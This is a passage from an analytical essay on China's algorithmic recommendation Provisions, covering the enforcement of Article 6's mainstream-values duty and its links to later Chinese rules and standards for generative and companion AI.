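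The four agencies behind the Provisions jointly ran another campaign from November 2024 to 14 February 2025. The Standard's *China launches campaign to enhance governance over algorithm issues* lists the campaign's main targets as repetitive recommendations, manipulated rankings, the reckless pursuit of profit, and price discrimination based on users' data.

The lawyer Cai Ming describes the campaign's inspection checklist in *“清朗行动”视角下的算法合规路径与实务参考*. Platforms had to let users skip the selection of interest tags, view and manage their tags, and mark content as "not interested". They also needed an anti-addiction mechanism that inspectors could see and assess. They had to publish the ranking rules for hot search lists and keep logs of times, positions and popularity scores. The original price of a product had to be the same for every user. None of the items Cai describes tests whether a feed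 upholds mainstream values.

Many of the resulting changes concerned "information cocoons", the Chinese term for feeds that keep showing users more of the same. Dou (2025), in *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms as China Cracks Down on Info*, reports that Douyin introduced a tool that lets users review and adjust their content preferences. Xiaohongshu, a lifestyle and shopping app, added an "Explore More" button. A CAC official acknowledged in May 2025 that some features did not work well and that the quality of recommendations remained low.

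Yicai's editorial *加强平台数据、算法等方面监管需要更多“工具”* (2026) credits the campaign with getting several leading platforms to improve their weighted recommendation of positive-energy content, along with user choice, variety and transparency. The campaign's known checklist had no test for positive energy. Companies may have increased their promotion of it on their own initiative to please the regulator, or officials may have requested it privately.

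In their next major initiative, in January 2026, regulators issued a trial "negative list" of prohibited algorithmic practices for food delivery, ride-hailing, freight, e-commerce, travel and ticketing. The list did not cover content feeds. Trivium China's *CAC unveils algorithm negative list for life services platforms* (2026) reports that the CAC summoned a large group of platforms on 3 February to demand that they implement it. By May, companies including Meituan, JD.com and Didi had introduced 63 measures, according to Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026). Several promised not to assign orders by a worker's sex or age, and platforms largely stopped fining couriers for late deliveries.

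The CAC complained that some companies corrected problems selectively or waited for competitors to move first. It threatened penalties for serious violations but announced none at the time. If companies hold back on correcting delivery times, which anyone can measure, they can probably hold back even more on promoting positive energy.

### Action on values

No known penalty cites Article 6. The cases Yicai uses to show tougher enforcement concern commerce. Regulators fined the travel company Ctrip in July 2026 for abuse of market dominance, and in September they investigated commissions and opaque algorithms at four other travel platforms.

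Regulators may still enforce the duty without such a penalty. Article 32 refers breaches of Article 6 to other laws and rules, so a regulator punishing a platform for its values might cite only those. Officials can also get a platform to comply at a meeting, without a formal decision.

Regulators punish people who make unwelcome content. In August 2026 the CAC announced action against more than 1,840 group livestreaming accounts for violations including sexually suggestive performances, humiliating punishments and pressure on viewers to send paid gifts. Global Times' *China’s cyberspace regulator penalizes over 1,840 accounts for misconduct in group livestreaming* (2026) reports that the penalties ranged from comment restrictions to permanent livestreaming bans. They applied to accounts and an agency managing performers, not to the systems that had recommended the streams.

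The CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen (2026), gives much larger totals in *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民*. From 2021 to 2025, the authorities ran more than 60 campaigns, removed 828 million items of unlawful and harmful information and took action against 170 million accounts. *抖音上线“算法体验”小程序*, a report on Douyin's interactive guide to its algorithm, puts uploads to the app at over 100 million a day, so five years of campaigns across the Chinese internet removed about as many items as Douyin receives in eight days. Zhuang does not break the total down by type of violation, and the number of removals does not measure how much positive energy users saw.

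Officials are dissatisfied with platforms' feeds. Zhejiang Propaganda (2026), the provincial propaganda department's account, complains in the commentary *“流量权力”不得任性* that some very large platforms prefer to push mindless short dramas, emotional stories and borderline sexual videos. It calls for building value orientation into how platforms distribute content, which the Provisions had made a duty more than four years earlier. Yang, the law dean who wants positive energy to attract heavy traffic, still lists excessive entertainment and poor taste among the problems to solve.

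The Chinese scholars Wu and Wang (2025) argue in *从公共镜像到算法商品* that opaque algorithms and the sale of attention have turned hot search lists into commodities, which has eroded mainstream values and weakened the Party's control of the media. Such complaints are some evidence that Article 6 has not yet made Chinese platforms uniformly wholesome, though they come from people who want more guidance and so are not a neutral measure of what is in the feeds.

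### The 2025 industry standard

An industry standard for recommendation algorithms would be a natural place to find any measurable test of mainstream values. The Internet Society of China, an industry association, issued such a standard, T/ISC 0091—2025 (*互联网平台企业推荐算法管理规范*), on 24 November 2025. It is a "group standard", which companies adopt voluntarily. The drafters came from a government research institute and from companies including Kuaishou, Alibaba, Meituan and Didi, so they knew how these systems work.

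The first principle in the standard is upholding mainstream value orientation. Under it, platforms should identify "high-quality, compliant" content and recommend it more strongly, while limiting the spread of vulgar, inferior and illegal content. This turns a political phrase into something closer to quality control, but the standard does not define high quality or specify how much more strongly platforms should recommend such content.

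The section on evaluation requires companies to assess whether recommended content is "healthy and positive" and whether it includes harmful information. It then suggests three metrics for recommender systems:

- **coverage:** how wide a range of content the system recommends;
- **accuracy:** how well recommendations match users' interests;
- **satisfaction:** what users report or technical methods detect.

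None of the three metrics measures mainstream values, and promoting those values could reduce accuracy. In the invented example, the user's behaviour favours gossip, so moving the rescue story into first place would probably lower the accuracy score. A company could do well on all three metrics with a varied, popular feed that contained no Party theory.

The standard requires platforms to keep trending lists objective and fair, filter out illegal or unsuitable items and have staff review the results, but it does not repeat the duty in Article 11 of the Provisions to present mainstream content on these lists. It also recommends letting users adjust the strength of each type of content, with no exception for official material. Overall, it gives engineers several instructions on what to remove and how to vary a feed, but little guidance on how to promote the Party's values.

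### Do limits on addiction conflict with official content?

Official communicators use many of the techniques that make feeds hard to stop using. Lu and Pan found that official accounts' trending videos were very short and were brighter than those from any other type of account, features that earlier research links to attention. In a separate study, *Capturing Clicks*, Lu and Pan analysed the titles of 197,303 propaganda posts by 213 city governments on WeChat and found that governments across China used clickbait to make propaganda more visible. Zhuang, whose agency campaigns against addictive algorithms, praises one official production for drawing more than 7.99 billion views.

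Companies have adopted some limits on use. Tencent told the Nanning forum that its video service reminds people to rest at night and that it has improved its mode for minors. The industry standard recommends similar night-time prompts. To counter addiction, it also advises platforms to vary the feed by spacing out similar items.

A more varied feed might break an information cocoon but also keep people scrolling for longer. Douyin's president, Han Shangyou, told the forum that users quickly tire of a feed with only one kind of content, which is partly why Douyin's model has more than 100 objectives. Beijing Review, a state magazine, still treats compulsive scrolling as an unresolved problem. In *Who Is Accountable for Society's Addiction to Scrolling?*, 彭 (2026) asks what platforms owe society beyond compliance.

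The two policies are compatible in principle, because a platform can raise the share of official content while reducing total use. Suppose someone watches 100 videos a day, 10 of them official. If the app cuts the total to 60 and doubles the official share to 20%, that person sees 12 official videos instead of 10.

The commercial difficulty is that the platform in this example loses 40% of its views, and the extra official videos may hold attention less well than the ones they replace. The platform would earn more by choosing official videos that people already want to watch, so that they keep watching for longer. Propaganda departments that judge their work by views have little reason to object.

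## Whether the rule sets a value target for AI

A value target states which values developers should build an AI system to serve, not just what the system must not do. The first paragraph of Article 6 of the Provisions, on mainstream values and positive energy, reads like a value target, while the second lists prohibitions. The Provisions apply to recommender systems, which are among the most widely used forms of AI.

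No commentator is known to have described Article 6 in terms of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The closest is Bundtzen (2022), in *What China's Sweeping Algorithm Regulation means for Digital Governance Globally*, from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation. She writes that the rule makes recommendations "align" with the Party's "values", but she uses "align" in its everyday sense. Calling Article 6 a value target is therefore an inference from its text and from commentary that uses other terms.

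### Foreign readings

In August 2021 DigiChina asked three specialists to comment on the draft. In *Experts Examine China's Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations*, Toner (2021) called much of it "common sense stuff", such as keeping user data secure, but described the value clauses as specific to China's controlled information environment. She was more interested in the new technical duties, and asked how a ban on addictive models could work for an app like Douyin, whose algorithm optimises for keeping people on it.

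In the same collection, Rogier Creemers of Leiden University treated the draft as an extension of content control. Existing controls removed information through censorship and supplied it through propaganda, but the CAC had never made a comprehensive attempt to regulate which information people see first. Creemers also noted that the draft did not cover algorithms that government bodies use.

Paul Triolo, then at the Paulson Institute, distinguished less sharply between the ideological clauses and the rest. He grouped positive energy with the bans on models that encourage addiction or excessive spending, as parts of a policy to make technology companies benefit society as well as earn profits. Chinese officials describe the policy in similar terms. All three specialists were discussing the draft, but the agencies kept the first paragraph of Article 6 unchanged, so their remarks also apply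 to the final rule.

An article in The Diplomat about the same draft supports its protections against addiction, price discrimination and harm to minors. But it calls the value clauses an overreach and a sign of a "paternalistic and authoritarian state" that makes companies responsible for promoting its values.

Bundtzen, who wrote after the final text came out, is more suspicious of the consumer protections. She argues that China has borrowed the language of digital governance to justify control, and that any choices users get stay within what the Party considers positive energy. Her summary gives the rules too much credit in one respect, because it cites a ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags" that the agencies had removed from the final text.

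### Chinese readings

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Standardized Algorithm Recommendations* (2022), an explanation published two days after the Provisions took effect, doesn't mention Article 6. It links the rule's ethics to the general principles of Article 4 and the ban on addictive models in Article 8, which it quotes in the wording of the draft. A law firm's survey by 解 and colleagues also leaves out the value clauses. It lists the main points of the Provisions as registering algorithms, avoiding unreasonable price differences, offering an off switch and protecting minors and the elderly. The omission suggests that the firm doesn't see the value clauses as its clients' main legal risk.

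Scholars of Marxism give values a much larger place, though they usually start from Xi's 2019 call to harness algorithms and not from Article 6. Wan, who teaches at Sun Yat-sen University, sees three claims to power in Xi's phrase:

- **Leadership:** the Party, and not capital, should decide the direction in which algorithms develop.
- **Management:** regulators should correct the technology's obsession with efficiency, partly by making algorithms more open and protecting people's rights to see, correct and delete their data.
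- **Discourse power:** official media should regain influence over how people talk about public affairs, by dropping their preachy style and by resisting Western values.

Wan wants developers to embed core socialist values at every stage of developing, designing and using algorithms. Jiang Junming (2024), in *推荐算法影响下主流意识形态传播的挑战及应对策略*, explains how they might do it. Platforms would give mainstream ideology a higher weight and change the mix of content available for recommendation. They would also turn "positive emotions and mainstream values" into data models for recommender systems to learn from. When a system detected that a user's thinking had become rigid, it would push a set amount of content the user dislikes.

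Jiang is in effect describing a value target, though not by that name, that applies even to the model's training. But Jiang was proposing this two years after Article 6 took effect, and there would have been little need to propose it if platforms had already been building their systems this way.

Official commentators disagree about whether technology is neutral. Wang Yuxin (2026), in the *People's Daily* commentary *什么内容被放大，是平台价值导向的直接投射*, writes that people set the rules of an algorithm, so absolute "technological neutrality" does not exist, and that what a platform amplifies directly reflects its values. Four months later, Zhejiang Propaganda writes that traffic is neutral and that technology is neither good nor evil in itself. Both still argue that platforms should promote better content, so the official case for steering algorithms evidently does not depend on the claim, often repeated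 by Chinese scholars, that every line of code carries values.

### Testing the value-target reading

Article 6 gives this reading some support. The sentence that names the values also requires companies to improve their recommendation mechanisms, which links the values to system design. Article 2 also covers generative algorithms, which matters in practice because China's 2026 measures on human-like AI require providers of companion chatbots to register their algorithms under the Provisions.

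A simple formula shows what is missing. Suppose a platform ranks each item like this:

score = predicted engagement + λ × V

Here V is how well the item agrees with mainstream values, and λ is the weight given to that agreement. Article 6 implies that V should matter but does not define V or set λ, so a company could choose a λ close to zero and still say it takes values into account.

Article 6 binds companies, not models. By itself, this is a weak objection to reading the rule as a value target for AI, since a law can only give duties to people and organisations, and a duty to build a system in a certain way would still set a target for the system. A stronger version of the objection is that a company can promote mainstream values through hand-edited lists, without changing its model.

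The lack of a measure is a more serious problem. Xiong Jie, an IT professional who supports the Provisions, explained the difficulty in an article on the Chinese news site Guancha that the think tank CSIS translated as *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off* (2022). If an inspector finds one banned post, the platform's review process has clearly failed, but the effects of a recommender system show up only statistically, over a long time and across many users. Xiong was writing about the audits that Article 8 requires. Article 6 is harder still to audit, because it has no equivalent to the hours of use that an inspector can count when looking for addiction.

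The Diplomat adds that a recommender system balances many objectives using constantly changing data, so specific results are often impossible to reproduce. If an inspector and a company disagree about why a patriotic video reached so few people, they may not be able to rerun the ranking to find out.

The Provisions set no penalty for breaching Article 6. This mostly affects how hard companies will try to comply. It has less bearing on whether the article sets a target, because a duty can state a clear aim without a fine.

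On balance, Article 6 gives companies a value target in the political sense, because it names the values their services should promote, but an engineer could not use it as a specification.

### A target that moves

V can also change while the text of Article 6 stays the same. The 2019 list of favoured content includes the Party's major decisions, so a new decision can change what counts as mainstream on the day the Party announces it.

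China's birth policy shows how large such a change could be. If Article 6 had applied in 2010, a video celebrating one-child families would have matched Party policy. The state now allows couples to have three children and wants more births, so the same video would fit much less well. A platform that had trained a model to recognise positive energy from old examples would need to relabel them and retrain the model.

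The meanings of many legal terms, including "public order" and "good faith", shift over time. "Mainstream value orientation" and "positive energy" are unusual because one organisation, the Party, can change their meaning by changing its own policy. The Party can therefore correct a mistake quickly, but a company can't know what it has agreed to build towards.

### Value clauses in later AI rules

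Chinese regulators have repeated the value language in several later rules. The provisions on deep synthesis, or synthetic media, in force since January 2023, list promoting core socialist values among their purposes. Article 4(1) of the 2023 interim measures on generative AI requires anyone who provides or uses a generative AI service to uphold those values. The clause then lists what they may not generate, such as incitement to subvert the state, material that damages the national image, ethnic hatred and pornography. It mentions neither mainstream value orientation nor positive energy.

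The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654—2025, shows how such a clause becomes a test. It took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is recommended, but it supports the registration and testing of generative AI services that can influence public opinion. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu were among the organisations that drafted it. An appendix lists 31 risks, and companies must write at least 2,000 test questions that together cover them all.

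| Group of risks | Number of risks | Minimum questions for each risk |
|---|---|---|
| Content that violates core socialist values | 8 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 20 |
| Inaccurate or unreliable answers in specialised services | 2 | 20 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so a company can choose how to distribute the other 870. To pass, a model must avoid all 31 risks in at least 90% of the sampled answers. The standard defines model-generated content as what the model produces directly, before any other processing, so a company should not be able to reach 90% by filtering the output of a model that would otherwise fail. Article 6 has no comparable test of the model itself.

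In this test, a model upholds core socialist values if its answers avoid eight kinds of forbidden content, including separatism, terrorism, obscenity, and "false and harmful information". None of the eight covers whether the answers promote prosperity, dedication or friendship. Equality is one of the twelve core values, but the standard puts discrimination in a separate group.

Some of those kinds are broad: an accurate answer about a famine or a corruption scandal could arguably harm the national image. A note in CSET's translation of a related draft standard on training data, *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, explains that "safety" there includes censoring content that criticises Party rule or shows China in an unflattering light.

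Under the standard, a model can't pass by refusing every political question. Companies must write at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The questions it should answer must cover subjects including China's system, beliefs, image, history and heroic martyrs. The model must therefore say something about China's system without harming the national image. This probably leaves a narrow range of acceptable answers, and the requirement is the closest the standard comes to demanding a favourable view.

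The standard also affects what a model learns. Developers must sample each data source before collecting from it, and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". Assessors later check by hand at least 4,000 training items of each type, such as text or images, and 96% or more must be acceptable.

Companies must update their test questions at least once a month and their library of at least 10,000 banned keywords at least once a week. This lets the test follow a change in Party policy within days, without an amendment to the standard. It is uncertain how strictly companies follow these requirements. CSET, which translated the standard, doubts that regulators can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely.

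The measures on human-like AI, issued in April 2026 and in force since 15 July, cover services that simulate a personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, such as AI companions. Article 8 bans these services from generating content that violates core socialist values, and Article 11 requires their training data to conform to those values. Unlike the Provisions, the measures set their own fines for breaching these duties. Where no law or administrative regulation covers a breach, a provider can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if it refuses to correct the breach or the breach is serious.

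The December 2025 draft encouraged providers to build "an ecosystem of applications" that fits core socialist values, but it did not list violating those values among the prohibited activities. The final text dropped the encouragement and added the prohibition. It also dropped the draft's requirement for datasets that reflect traditional Chinese culture. Regulators replaced these aims with a minimum requirement, presumably because a minimum is easier to enforce.

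The measures do regulate the aims of a service in one respect. Article 10 forbids providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. It does not restrict developers' choice of other goals.

One Chinese scholar does see a positive programme of values in this approach. In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, Xin Yanyan (2026) compares the draft measures with New York and California laws on AI companions. Xin argues that American law treats AI as a value-neutral tool, lets users decide how they relate to it and intervenes mainly to prevent self-harm and suicide. Chinese regulation, in Xin's account, emphasises building values into AI because it regards users as vulnerable. This is close to the value-target reading, but Xin is discussing companion chatbots, not Article 6.

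### Who should choose the values

Critics' deeper objection is that a single authority decides what is good for every user. Someone who dislikes one platform's recommendations can try another, but Article 6 applies to every platform in mainland China. Graham Webster of Stanford, quoted by Bundtzen, calls the Provisions a potentially "powerful lever" for extending propaganda and public opinion guidance into automated systems.

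Chinese writers reply that engagement-driven ranking imposes values too. Wang observes that algorithms favour conflict and extreme opinions when they give too much weight to interactions and completed views. This content then climbs the popular lists and earns money for the accounts that post it. Jiang goes further and denies that users have real "freedom of interest", because a recommender system helps to create the interests it supposedly serves. If Jiang is right, a platform can't defend its feed by saying it only gives people what they want.

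This is a good argument against treating engagement as neutral, but it does not show that the Party should choose the values instead. If recommendations shape people's interests, a feed that promotes official content shapes them too, and an interest in Party theory acquired that way is no freer than an interest in celebrity gossip. Jiang also concedes that users often mark mainstream content as "not interested", and that officials who respond by pushing more of it can provoke resistance.

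Democratic governments face a similar problem. Daphne Keller, also at Stanford, points out that regulating what algorithms amplify still requires somebody to draw a line between harmful and harmless content. Bundtzen looks for measures that avoid such judgements or spread them among many people. One is "middleware", proposed by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, which would let users choose an independent service to rank what they see on a platform. Another is to remove the share button once people have passed a post on twice. People could still copy and paste the post, but all posts, harmful or not, would spread more slowly.

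Chinese users can avoid engagement-driven ranking only by switching personalisation off, and platforms have made that unattractive. When Xiong tried it in 2022 on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, the app's main selection showed no more than three new items a day. Zhejiang Propaganda proposes that platforms publish the main indicators and weights that determine how content spreads, and state which content they promote heavily. The proposal is aimed at commercial favouritism, but publishing the weights would also show users how much a platform favours positive energy.
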